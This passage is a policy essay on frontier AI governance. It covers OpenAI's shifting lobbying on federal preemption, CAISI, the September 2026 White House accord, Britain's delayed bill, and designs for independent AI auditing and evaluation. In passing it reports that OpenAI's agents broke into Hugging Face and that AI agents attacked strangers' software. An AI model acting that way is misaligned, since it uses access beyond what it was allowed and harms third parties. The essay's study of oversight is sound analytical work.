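| March 2025 | Cooperation on a "purely voluntary and optional basis" | "relief from the 781 and counting proposed AI-related bills" |
| June 2026 | Congress should "require CAISI to conduct evaluations of the most capable frontier models" | With a federal framework in place, "the preemption of state laws that seek to regulate the same frontier safety risks" |
| September 2026 | "The United States needs mandatory, capability-based national regulation" | "Until Congress acts, states should continue to move to fill the vacuum" |

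The June wording comes from OpenAI's public policy agenda (OpenAI, 2026), which calls for Congress to strengthen CAISI as the government's "primary institution for frontier AI safety". The agenda does not name a sum, but the Associated Press reported in November that OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the center more money and support. In July, Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, praised California, New York and Illinois for passing similar laws, but he also wanted states to avoid "highly technical reviews that are better handled by federal experts". A strong CAISI was therefore still part of his argument for limiting state action.

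The September wording comes from Lehane's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026). On the same day, OpenAI endorsed four California bills, including two on independent assessors and auditors of AI. NDTV's *OpenAI Seeks US Rules On Powerful AI Amid Anthropic Researcher's Warning* reports that the company had previously lobbied against some of the four bills, and that the change brought it closer to Anthropic, which already supported tighter regulation.

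OpenAI gave up little by endorsing the bills. The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* reports that all four had already passed the legislature and that Newsom signed the two on assessors and auditors that same day. OpenAI's call for a mandatory national law matters more, because Congress had not passed one and the company could be held to what it said. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face two months earlier, so the company also had good reason to expect a law whether or not it supported one.

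### Preemption and CAISI in Congress

Attempts to block state AI laws began before Congress had much to replace them with. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. A second attempt, in the annual defense bill, also failed (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026).

President Trump then tried to discourage state AI laws without Congress. In December 2025 he directed the Commerce Department to withhold some of its $42.5 billion in broadband funding from states whose AI laws it considered onerous. The department that houses CAISI, whose tests are voluntary, was therefore also told to penalize states for some binding rules. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia objected, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With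 Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that offered states and the public more in return. It would write CAISI into law and give it $300 million over three years, an average of $100 million a year, or ten times its present budget. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have to publish safety plans, report serious incidents and hire licensed auditors every six months, and could be fined up to $1 million per violation per day. For three years, states could not regulate how companies build models, though they could still regulate how people use them. Labor unions and consumer groups rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times.

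In this draft, a binding federal law would replace binding state laws, whereas OpenAI's March 2025 proposal would have replaced them with voluntary testing. CAISI would help run the new system by certifying the auditors, though Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI* describes CAISI's own standards and guidelines as voluntary. The federal duties would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

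Obernolte and Trahan later split the draft into 11 bills to get it through the House committees. The safety rules went into the FRONTIER Act, which Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes as a uniform national standard meant to avoid a patchwork. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December.

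The Democrats then won both chambers in the November elections. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Trahan has been rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte. Her new version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. For example, if the federal law required an audit every six months and a state required one every three, the state's rule would survive, whereas the June draft could have overridden it. In March, Senator Marsha Blackburn had proposed a third approach, overriding state laws only where they conflict with the federal one.

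Trahan's version would remove most of what OpenAI asked for in 2025. The bill was still under revision at the start of December, and the new Congress meets in January.

### Capture, shared interest or both

OpenAI's June blueprint for federal law would require a CAISI evaluation before release. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* that the blueprint exceeded his expectations "a lot", but cautioned that the details of implementation would matter. Some of those details are weak, since CAISI could not block a release and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline.

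The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) adds, in a marked-up copy of the blueprint, that the blueprint does not define "severe risk", a term on which several of the duties depend. CAISI would also develop some of the missing test methods with the companies whose models it tests. The institute concludes that the requirement would bind companies only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up. If CAISI could test one model a month and two developers each planned a release in March, one of them could wait for the deadline to pass.

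A company that wanted an empty requirement would therefore want a small CAISI. OpenAI has asked for a bigger one, which counts against the most cynical reading. The request would cost OpenAI little, since Congress would pay, but a bigger CAISI would make the deadline harder to exploit.

OpenAI and the public also share some interests. A company would rather face one competent federal tester than several states with different demands. CAISI can also give the company information about weapons and foreign hackers that it could not get alone, and the public gets a better test. But critics close to the White House told reporters that the leading companies want rules that protect their dominance and raise costs for smaller competitors, according to NDTV. OpenAI answers that the rules should cover only a handful of well-resourced laboratories. That would exempt most small companies, but not one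 that was about to catch up with the leaders.

Capture requires a policy that leaves the public worse off, not just a company acting in its own interest. The March 2025 proposal, which Congress did not accept, could have met that definition. States would have lost the power to pass laws like SB 53, and the public would have received tests that any company could decline. The 2026 proposals are harder to classify because they would impose real duties on OpenAI but limit states' ability to impose stricter ones.

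Both motives are probably present. Trahan's rewrite may help separate them, because it would strengthen federal rules without protecting companies from stricter state laws. Lehane wrote in September that harmonization "does not mean freezing requirements in place", so OpenAI could support her version without contradicting itself. If OpenAI campaigns against the bill because it leaves state laws alone, that would suggest its support for federal oversight depended on preemption.

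### The White House accord

While Congress was still working on its bills, President Trump signed a voluntary accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on September 29, 2026, as NDTV Profit (2026) reported in *'Robust Internal Control'*. The signatories include Meta, which had not appeared in CAISI's public testing agreements, but not Microsoft, which has one.

The companies promised to keep internal controls over their models, have a board committee oversee them and work with "independent auditors". The auditors would assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, according to the copy of the agreement that Hindustan Times describes. In an apparent response to the summer's incidents, the companies also said they would try to make sure their tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".

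The audits judge a model by whether it does what its developer intended. An auditor could catch an agent that broke into a stranger's server against its developer's wishes. But if a developer deliberately built a model that gave detailed answers about pathogens, the audit would not count those answers as a failure, because the model would be working as intended.

The accord has no legal force, and Trump called it "morally binding". It might still be enforced indirectly, because the Federal Trade Commission can sue companies that deceive consumers, and knowingly breaking a public promise might count as deception. The commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, but nobody in the administration seems to have proposed enforcing the accord this way.

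Little is known about how the accord will be monitored. Trump said he would name someone to oversee it, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026). His announcement of the force five days after the signing, as Hindustan Times reports it, did not mention checking whether companies keep their promises. The reported terms give CAISI no role either, and no audit results appear to be public yet.

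So the accord, unlike a testing institute, could weaken demand for a law without giving officials new knowledge. OpenAI signed it 20 days after writing that the country needed more than voluntary commitments. Lehane had also written that industry standards should complement mandatory rules, not replace them, so the company can say it wants both. Trump has shown no sign that he does, and has repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax".

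### Britain's missing bill

The Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. The new government repeated the promise more cautiously that July. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said a bill would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and turn the institute into an independent public body. At that point the government treated the institute as a step towards a law.

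The government did not introduce the bill. In February 2025 *The Guardian* reported that ministers had delayed it to stay in line with the Trump administration. If that report is right, the institute was not the main cause of the delay, though it may have made the delay easier to defend.

In July 2026 Andy Burnham became prime minister and raised the AI minister's post to Cabinet level. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, had already defended the voluntary system to Parliament without ruling out a law. The law firm TLT (2026) reports that he later told Reuters the government would consider formal regulation if voluntary safeguards no longer protected the public adequately. TLT thinks the government is likely to bring in accountability measures for AI systems that act on their own.

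Narayan does not seem to have explained what would count as failure. He did not treat the July incident in UK AISI's own tests as enough, which is defensible because the institute found no resulting harm. But the law should prevent harm, so a government that waits for it may act too late. A clearer test would be whether a developer refuses the institute access or releases a model before fixing a weakness that the institute considered serious.

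The government's September 7 paper, *Artificial intelligence update*, did not list a frontier AI bill. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights (2026), in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, called for a comprehensive law and a single regulator. Britain has one of the world's most capable testing institutes, but the government has not published a bill more than two years after the manifesto.

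### What the order of events can show

At first sight, the record across governments supports the substitution claim.

| Government | Testing institute | Binding law on frontier developers | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | UK AISI, November 2023 | None; promised in 2024 | Institute first, no law yet |
| US federal | CAISI, November 2023 | None; bills in Congress | Institute first, no law yet |
| EU | AI Office, early 2024 | AI Act, proposed in 2021, in force since August 2024 | The law's design came first, and the office enforces it |
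| California | None | SB 53, signed in September 2025 | Law only |
| New York | None that tests models | RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 | Law only |
| Illinois | None | SB 315, 2026 | Law only |

The two governments without a law both have an institute, while the three states have laws but no institute. The EU has both, and it has the power to demand access to models.

Six cases are too few to rule out chance. Three of the six governments have an institute, and two lack a law. If institutes and laws were unrelated, there would still be a one in five chance that both governments without a law had an institute (3/6 × 2/5 = 1/5). This calculation treats the states as independent, but New York and Illinois followed California, and OpenAI encourages states to copy one another, which Lehane calls "reverse federalism". If the three states count as one case, the chance rises to one in two.

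Other differences between the governments could explain the pattern even if institutes don't take the place of binding rules. US states legislated partly because Congress had not, and a state could hardly afford an institute like the UK AISI. Congress has also failed for years to pass a general privacy law, and a testing institute can't explain that failure. The EU began designing its law two years before anyone had proposed an AI safety institute.

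The causation could also run the other way. A government that already does not want to regulate AI may set up an institute to have something to show. The American case only partly fits this explanation. President Biden issued an order on reporting safety tests in the same week that the institute was announced. Trump kept the institute but not the order, though he opposed regulation regardless.

Changes within one country are a little more informative. If a respected tester reduces demand for law, demand should rise when the tester becomes weaker. The administration stopped CAISI from publishing its reports in June 2026, and by September many more people in Washington wanted a law. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, which explains the change much better than the missing reports do.

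Officials' written reasons for accepting or rejecting a bill are more useful than a count of countries. Newsom's veto message shows that he considered the institute relevant to his decision, but not how much it influenced him. British ministers' papers from early 2025, when they delayed the frontier bill, might show whether anyone argued that UK AISI's voluntary access made the bill less urgent. They could also show that officials at the institute had been pressing for the bill all along.

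## Dividing safety research and evaluation between public and private bodies

Governments can require tests without running them. Illinois will require large developers to hire private auditors, the Federation of American Scientists wants a federal clearinghouse to assign auditors to companies, and Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let outside evaluators work among their staff. These arrangements differ mainly in who picks the evaluator and who can dismiss them. Evidence from pollution control and aviation suggests that these differences matter a great deal.

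### Which tasks suit which body

The developer usually knows the most about a model, which is a reason to let it do the testing, but relying on its tests is risky because it also gains the most from a reassuring result. Secrecy and cost limit who can do some of the work, because only a government can bring classified knowledge of weapons to a test, and a small non-profit cannot afford the largest experiments. It also matters whether a second tester can repeat the work, because that could expose a careless or dishonest first tester.

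The table applies these five criteria to six tasks. The last column is a judgement, and a government with very few testers might reasonably choose differently.

| Task | Who holds the information | Who gains from a favorable answer | Secrets involved | Cost, and whether others can repeat it | Suggested home |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability tests | Developer has the model; government knows about weapons | Developer | Weapons knowledge | High; only testers with the same access can repeat them | Public institute |
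| Safeguard tests | Developer has the designs; many outsiders know how to attack them | Developer | Working attacks | Moderate; several teams can try | Public institute and private testers |
| Audits of company procedures | Developer's records and staff | Developer, and an auditor who wants to be rehired | Trade secrets | Moderate; a second auditor can check the same records | Private auditors whom a public body assigns |
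| Monitoring after release | Developer's logs, users and victims | Developer | Users' private conversations | High to collect, cheaper to sample | Developer collects; public bodies and researchers sample |
| Basic alignment research | Often nobody yet | Nobody in particular, until a product depends on it | Few | Varies; others can repeat published experiments | Companies, universities and public institutes |
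| Standard-setting | Engineers, regulators and affected people | Companies whose habits become the standard | Few | Low; repetition does not settle a choice of values | Public body, with engineers advising |

A government can often get both knowledge and independence by splitting a task. For example, only the developer can record millions of conversations with its model, but someone else can decide whether they reveal a problem. Similarly, developers should keep running their own tests before release, but officials need conclusions from someone with less to gain.

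Setting standards is sometimes a job for engineers, but it can also involve decisions usually left to voters or courts. *Regulatory Markets*, by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, gives the example of steam boilers, which used to explode on American riverboats. In 1836 the private Franklin Institute wrote standards for building and maintaining them. Everyone agreed that boilers should not explode, so there was little for voters to decide. Hadfield and Clark contrast this with an international technical document on AI that offers statistical measures of bias, which judges and juries usually assess case by case.

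A Chinese standard for generative AI sets numerical limits on refusals. A model must refuse at least 95 percent of the test questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 percent of those it should answer. Engineers can measure both rates and explain that raising the first usually raises the second. But they have no special authority to decide how many students' harmless questions are worth refusing to prevent one dangerous answer.

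### Auditors that factories did not choose

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the private auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator that tested a different system. Of 473 plants, 233 were randomly assigned to the new system and 240 stayed in the old one.

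In the new system, each plant got a randomly assigned auditor, so it could not choose a lenient one. Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, high enough to cover a proper audit. Independent engineers then revisited some of the plants and repeated a random sample of the measurements. Auditors knew these back-checks would happen but not which readings they would cover. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

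The old system was largely corrupt. Its auditors reported that 7 percent of plants broke the limit for particles in their smoke, but the back-checks showed that 59 percent did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Auditors who worked under both systems at once were more truthful under the new one.

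Plants in the new system also polluted less. Their emissions fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, which is modest compared with the differences between plants. Most of the fall came from the worst polluters, which faced the greatest risk of heavy penalties because the regulator tended to reserve them for extreme violations.

The experiment is unusually strong evidence because Duflo and colleagues chose at random which plants got the new system. But they changed how auditors were assigned, paid and checked all at once, so nobody can say how much randomly assigning auditors would help by itself.

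AI evaluators face the same conflict of interest, since those who want to be rehired have a reason to please the developer. The Gujarat results suggest that better rules can help even if the evaluators are no better, which is encouraging for a field with so few specialists. Back-checks would also work for any test with a fixed procedure. Suppose a public institute repeats a randomly chosen fifth of an evaluator's tests. If the evaluator has softened one result, the institute has a 20 percent chance of repeating that test. If the evaluator has softened five, the chance of repeating at least one of them is about 67 percent (1 − 0.8⁵).

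Other features of the experiment would be hard to reproduce. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and a legal limit for each pollutant, and two competent engineers using the same instrument should get similar readings. Finding weaknesses in a model depends much more on the evaluator's skill, so a second team that finds more may simply be better at it. An AI clearinghouse would also have to assign evaluators at random within each specialty, because an expert in accounting controls would not be qualified to test a model's knowledge of viruses. With three qualified teams and five developers, the evaluators and developers would soon all know each other.

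The regulator's power to punish also matters. Factory owners feared accurate readings because the state could punish their factories. CAISI has no such power, so random assignment might make a report on a dangerous model more honest without leading to any change in the model.

### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

Gujarat's auditors worked for separate firms, but the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had long let aircraft makers' own employees do much of its certification work. By the time Boeing developed the 737 MAX, about 1,500 Boeing employees could approve work on the FAA's behalf, and an FAA office of a few dozen people oversaw them. Boeing paid these employees and controlled their careers. In a 2016 company survey, 39 percent of those who answered said they had felt undue pressure, according to the House Transportation Committee's 2020 report on the aircraft.

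The committee's investigation focused on MCAS, software that could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilot. It acted on readings from one sensor, although the plane had two. Boeing first designed it for unusual high-speed maneuvers, then extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail surface about four times as far.

The FAA specialists who decided what pilots needed to learn did not know about this extension when they let Boeing leave MCAS out of the manual. They also did not know that a Boeing test pilot in a 2012 simulator session had taken more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and had judged the result catastrophic. Two planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, after faulty sensor readings set off MCAS, killing all 346 people on board.

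Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, though a jury acquitted one of them the following year. Some of the failure therefore came from Boeing withholding information, which could have misled government testers as well. Delegating certification work to Boeing made the problem worse, because FAA engineers who had done less of the work themselves were less likely to notice something was missing. The FAA had far more power than any AI testing institute and could have refused to certify the plane, but it did not know it had a reason to.

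The case shows how a test can go out of date before the product is on sale, but it does not prove that delegation always fails. Flying became much safer during decades when manufacturers' employees did a great deal of certification. AI developers, however, change their products far more often than Boeing does. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, by the former White House adviser Dean Ball, notes that companies make small updates to their models' weights almost weekly. An evaluator that approved a model three weeks ago may know little about the version customers are using now.

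### Who chooses, pays and punishes the evaluator

The proposals for AI fall between these two cases. Most keep the evaluator outside the company but differ on how much the company controls the evaluator's work.

| Design | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Who approves evaluators | Who can punish them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct government testing | Government | Taxpayers | Government | Ministers, through budgets and appointments |
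| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | Developer | Apparently nobody | Apparently nobody under the act itself |
| California AB 1405 | Usually the company | Usually the company | The state, through a register | The state agency that keeps the register |
| Federation of American Scientists' clearinghouse | Clearinghouse | Participating developers, through fees | Clearinghouse | Clearinghouse, presumably by ending accreditation |
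| Hadfield and Clark's regulatory markets | Developer, from a licensed list | Developer | Government | Government, by suspending or revoking the license |
| Ball's private governance | Developer, if it opts in | Presumably the developer | Government commission | Government commission, by revoking the license |

Direct testing gives the company no say in who does the work. In *Check Before Launch*, Third Way, a center-left American think tank, proposes making such testing compulsory for the most powerful models and banning the release of any that fail. It argues that CAISI's present budget is too small for reliable testing. IAPS's *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* summarizes a plan for a larger center with its own secure computers, which would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run. The average of $100 million a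 year in Obernolte and Trahan's June draft is within the range for running costs but might not cover the setup.

These sums are small compared with what developers spend, so money is probably not the main obstacle. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kicking the Tires* (2026) pointed out in May that it was unclear what legal authority would let the president compel developers to submit to vetting. Congress could grant that authority, but a larger center would still be vulnerable to the kind of political control CAISI has experienced.

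### The Illinois and California audit laws

Illinois has gone furthest in requiring private audits. Its legislature passed SB 315 by 110 to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate, so compulsory audits can win support from both parties (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). The act takes effect on January 1, 2027 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026), and the audits begin in 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

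Each year, a large developer must have an independent third party audit its compliance. The developer hires and pays the auditor, but the payment cannot depend on the results, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026). This rules out a bonus for a clean report, though the auditor can still hope that one will help it get next year's contract, which was also the problem in Gujarat.

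The bill the Illinois General Assembly passed requires the auditor to describe its methods, the information it reviewed and any conflicts of interest among its staff. The lead auditor must sign the report. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state. The developer can redact what it needs to to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it has to describe what it removed and why.

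If state officials ask to see the report, the developer can make the same redactions, but it must keep the full version while the model is in use and for five years afterwards. The act exempts full reports held by the state from freedom of information requests, so legislators seem to have expected officials to obtain one sometimes. Still, the audited company first decides what its regulator reads, and the regulator will find it hard to dispute the reason for a redaction if it cannot see the removed passage.

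A developer that skips the audit or breaks its own published safety framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for later violations. Only the state's attorney general can sue for it. The act does not appear to set any penalty for an auditor who writes a misleading report. The act also gives companies a reason to promise less, because an auditor can only compare a company's conduct with what its framework and the law require. It would be much harder to show that a developer broke a commitment to "test for biological risks where appropriate" than a commitment to run three named tests before every release.

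California's AB 1405 became law on September 9, 2026, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). It creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reports. A companion law, SB 813, sets out how outside organizations can assess whether AI systems comply with state law. An early version of AB 1405 put California's Government Operations Agency in charge of the register, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). By March 2026 the bill also banned conflicts of interest and had the agency handle reports of misconduct, according to a machine-written summary in AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*.

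Illinois's audit requirement and California's vetting of auditors under AB 1405 would work better together. Illinois does not seem to vet auditors, and AB 1405 itself does not seem to require audits of frontier developers. Neither law stops a company from choosing the most agreeable firm that qualifies.

### A clearinghouse between companies and auditors

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, comes closest to the Gujarat reform. It proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from developers and assign auditors to audits. An auditor would then depend on the clearinghouse for its next job. Garcia and Siegel Singh ignore the work of UK AISI and CAISI when they complain that AI safety claims still rely entirely on tests by companies or by vendors the companies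 select.

Garcia and Siegel Singh prefer private auditors to a federal testing agency partly because recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened agencies' independence and expertise, which they expect to increase partisan influence. CAISI's experience in 2026 makes this worry reasonable, but their clearinghouse would also be a federal body. A president who wanted to protect a favored company could appoint a friendly head, who would control accreditation for the whole industry.

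The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit American public companies, and the idea of a similar board for AI has been around for several years. *Financial Assurance*, from the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), lists it among suggestions from public comments. Such a board would train auditors, assess their qualifications and rule on conflicts of interest.

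In January 2026 the PCAOB got a new chair who had spent 40 years at Ernst & Young, one of the four largest firms it inspects. Gunderson Dettmer expected the new board to be friendlier to industry, in *A New Day at the PCAOB*. The inspectors' figures for 2025 showed a sharp fall in serious deficiencies at the four firms. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True* (2026) calculates that an improvement that large had a 1 in 14,000 chance of happening at random.

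The auditors may have improved, or the inspectors may have changed their methods or become more lenient. The new chair arrived too late to affect most of the 2025 inspections but could have affected how the board wrote them up. Outsiders cannot easily tell what changed, and they would have the same difficulty if an AI clearinghouse suddenly reported fewer bad audits. The clearinghouse should therefore publish its back-checks so that a university could compare them with the auditors' reports.

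The larger weakness of the proposal is that developers opt in to the fees. Gujarat's plants could not leave the system when they were assigned a strict auditor. If AI developers can leave, the clearinghouse has to satisfy them to keep their fees, and they regain influence over it. Congress could fix this by making the fee compulsory, but the proposal may have left it voluntary to improve its chance of passing.

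### Competing private regulators

Hadfield and Clark would give private bodies a larger role. In their model, a government requires developers to buy regulatory services from a licensed private regulator. The government sets the outcomes that these regulators must achieve and leaves them to devise the methods. The idea goes back at least to *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), which specified that regulators would compete on cost and efficiency but not on how well they met public goals, because any regulator that missed those goals would lose its license.

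Their main argument is that a paying market for oversight would attract engineers and capital to firms that answer partly to the government. Governments, they say, are slow to develop technical ways of controlling AI, while companies develop them under the direction of their own managers. An oversight firm might build software that automatically searches for ways around a model's safeguards, and sell the service to every developer.

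In their biological weapons example, the government would set a date by which developers had to hire a licensed testing company. A group of experts would grant licenses only to companies whose work justified "high confidence" that a model would not help terrorists make certain toxins, even under the strongest known attacks. The experts would decide what counted as high confidence, and would replace this general standard with more specific measures as they learned more.

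Hadfield and Clark accept that the government would need enough expertise to judge the private regulators it licenses, so a regulatory market would not remove the need for a body like CAISI. The government would also have to make the threat of losing a license realistic. For that, there must be several regulators, and customers must be able to switch between them. The government might have to limit each regulator's share of the market. There are about half a dozen frontier developers, so the market may support only two or three regulators.

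Judging regulators by outcomes works better for self-driving cars than for AI catastrophes. A government can count accidents among thousands of cars and soon see which regulator is too lenient. But suppose a good regulator keeps the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 a year and a lax one lets it rise to 3 in 1,000. After ten years, the good regulator would have about a 99 percent chance of a clean record, and the lax one about a 97 percent chance (0.997¹⁰). Their records would almost certainly look the same, and the lax one would probably be cheaper. The government would have to test models itself to tell the regulators apart, which is roughly what the expert group in the biological example would have to do.

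In Ball's version, developers could choose to meet a private body's safety standards and undergo an audit each year. In return, people harmed by a customer's misuse of a developer's model could not sue the developer unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Ball thinks such lawsuits are a poor way to govern AI, because judges and juries without technical knowledge would set the first standards in whatever cases happened to reach them. He compares developers to electricity companies, which are not liable for crimes committed with the electricity they supply.

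He also responds to the fear that developers would all choose the most lenient body. If the government revokes that body's license, every company that body certified loses its legal protection, including companies that did nothing wrong, so each developer has a reason to avoid a body that is careless with others. But the threat of revocation becomes less believable as more companies join. A commission might hesitate to expose four of the five largest developers to lawsuits on the same day, much as governments hesitate to close a very large bank.

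To keep the private bodies independent, Ball suggests making staff sell their shares, keeping recent industry employees off the boards, and limiting the proportion of staff from industry. All three measures would also be useful in a public institute. Unlike the other designs, his plan would take away some victims' right to compensation. He mentions that this problem could be reduced by limiting the protection to harms below a threshold such as $500 million.

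For dangerous capabilities, direct government testing seems the best of these designs, because the tests require secret information and the outcomes are too rare to show whether a private regulator is doing well. For audits of procedures, the evidence best supports a compulsory clearinghouse. Competing regulators might work well for frequent, measurable harms such as fraud.

### Evaluators inside the company

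An evaluator who arrives a few weeks before release sees a nearly finished product. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for third-party evaluators to be embedded in AI companies and committed Anthropic to having them. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

Embedded evaluators could learn things that even UK AISI does not, such as how a company trains its models and how it uses them internally before anyone outside knows they exist. They might also hear an engineer mention a failed test that never reached a formal report. An evaluator embedded at Boeing, for example, might have heard about the company's 2012 simulator result.

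Working closely with a developer's staff can also make evaluators less independent. American bank supervisors have long kept examiners inside the largest banks. David Beim, a finance professor, reviewed the New York Fed's supervision after the 2008 crisis and found that its examiners were often too deferential. One person told him of seeing regulatory capture set in within three weeks. Rotating evaluators between companies would help, though developers may object that this carries their secrets to competitors.

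Since September, neither company seems to have announced who its embedded evaluators will be, who will pay them, or whether they can publish findings or take them to a regulator without permission. The reported terms of the White House accord that both companies signed later that month include independent auditors but no embedded evaluators. Embedded evaluators will have better information than Gujarat's old auditors, but if the company can end the arrangement at will, they will have the same reason to be lenient. A government could improve on this cheaply by appointing the evaluators itself and requiring a company to explain publicly whenever it removes one.

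### What companies and universities study

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) examined who develops the methods that evaluators use. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six leading American universities. With the help of a language model, they identified 1,178 on safety and reliability and sorted them into eight categories.

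Strauss and colleagues divided credit for papers shared between institutions by the number of authors from each. By this count, universities produced 3,578 papers on generative AI and companies 1,527, but the company papers had more citations, about 120,000 compared with about 79,000. Safety and reliability made up 16 percent of company papers and 12 percent of university papers. The companies' safety work concentrated on alignment and on testing models, mostly before release. Universities did far more of the influential work on ethics and bias.

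Companies and universities both wrote little about what happens once people use the models. Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for words connected with medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion, copyright and a few other high-risk subjects. Matching papers made up 4 percent of the companies' papers on generative AI and 6 percent of the universities'. Universities published 53 papers on misinformation and companies published 8. Only 22 papers from the two groups combined dealt with behavioral risks such as flattery and persuasion, and none covered addiction or users forming relationships with chatbots.

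Strauss and colleagues attribute the gap partly to commercial incentives, since a company has little reason to publish evidence that could help someone sue it. They also blame an emphasis on existential risk, which draws attention to the model itself and away from the products built on it. Commercial incentives don't easily explain the universities' share, which was only two percentage points higher even though universities have no chatbot to protect. Universities lack the companies' logs of how people use the models, which probably holds back researchers who would otherwise study the subject.

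The numbers are rough. A keyword search misses papers that use other words, and a company may study addiction carefully without publishing anything. The collection also left out the full version of an OpenAI paper on training models to follow instructions, which has about 13,000 citations. The companies' lead in citations was therefore larger than it appears. The data also ends before AI agents began attacking strangers' software in 2026.

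Even so, the study helps show what public money should fund. Companies already pay for a lot of alignment research because it makes their products work better, so a public fund adds most by supporting alignment research with no early commercial use. UK AISI's Alignment Project could apply that test in its next funding round. Work on medical errors, persuasion and emotional dependence has a stronger claim to public funding, as does research on auditing. The study's search for terms about disclosure, auditing and standards found only 22 papers, even though several governments are about to rely on AI auditors.

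Researchers will need data from AI companies as well as grants. Strauss and colleagues propose that approved academics get limited samples of companies' usage records, that accredited auditors see more under confidentiality agreements, and that regulators be able to demand the rest. Companies would get some legal protection for what they share. Privacy is a serious problem because people tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages, and removing a name does not always hide who wrote something. A public institute could keep the records on its own secure computers and let researchers run their analyses there, similar to how statistical offices give economists access to tax data.

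### One model from training to release

Suppose a developer finishes training a model on March 1 and wants to release it on April 26. The developer's country has a public testing institute with a legal right of access, a compulsory clearinghouse for auditors, and a regulator that can delay a release, though no real country has all three.

1. In the first two weeks, the developer's engineers run their own tests while an embedded evaluator watches. The company can influence the record by abandoning a test that is going badly and reporting only the next attempt. The law therefore makes it log every run when it starts.
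2. From March 15 to April 5, the public institute tests for dangerous capabilities, using a version without safeguards. The company's engineers can steer it by being more helpful with some tests than others, and some of the institute's staff may hope to work for them. The institute chooses the tests, and people who recently worked for the company do not write the conclusions.
3. During the same three weeks, two private teams attack the safeguards. The clearinghouse picked them by lot from the teams with the right skills and pays them from a compulsory fee. The company can argue that the successful attacks are unrealistic, and sometimes it will be right. The institute repeats a random fifth of the results.
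4. An auditor from the clearinghouse checks whether the company followed its own safety framework. The company wrote the framework, so it influenced this result long before March. The regulator has to approve the framework to stop it from promising too little.
5. On April 12 the regulator receives all the reports and has two weeks to decide. The company can lobby ministers and warn that a foreign competitor is about to release something similar. The institute publishes its main conclusion on the same day that it sends it to the regulator, so nobody can quietly soften it first.
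6. After release, the company records how people use the model and reports serious incidents, which Illinois will require within 72 hours. It decides at first what counts as serious. Researchers who study a random sample of the records may notice what it left out.

On April 20, the company slightly loosens its safety filter after early customers complain that it blocks harmless requests. In the private teams' tests, the filter had blocked 97 percent of dangerous biology requests and 8 percent of harmless ones. It now blocks 90 percent of dangerous requests and 2 percent of harmless ones, so 100 of every 1,000 dangerous requests get an answer instead of 30.

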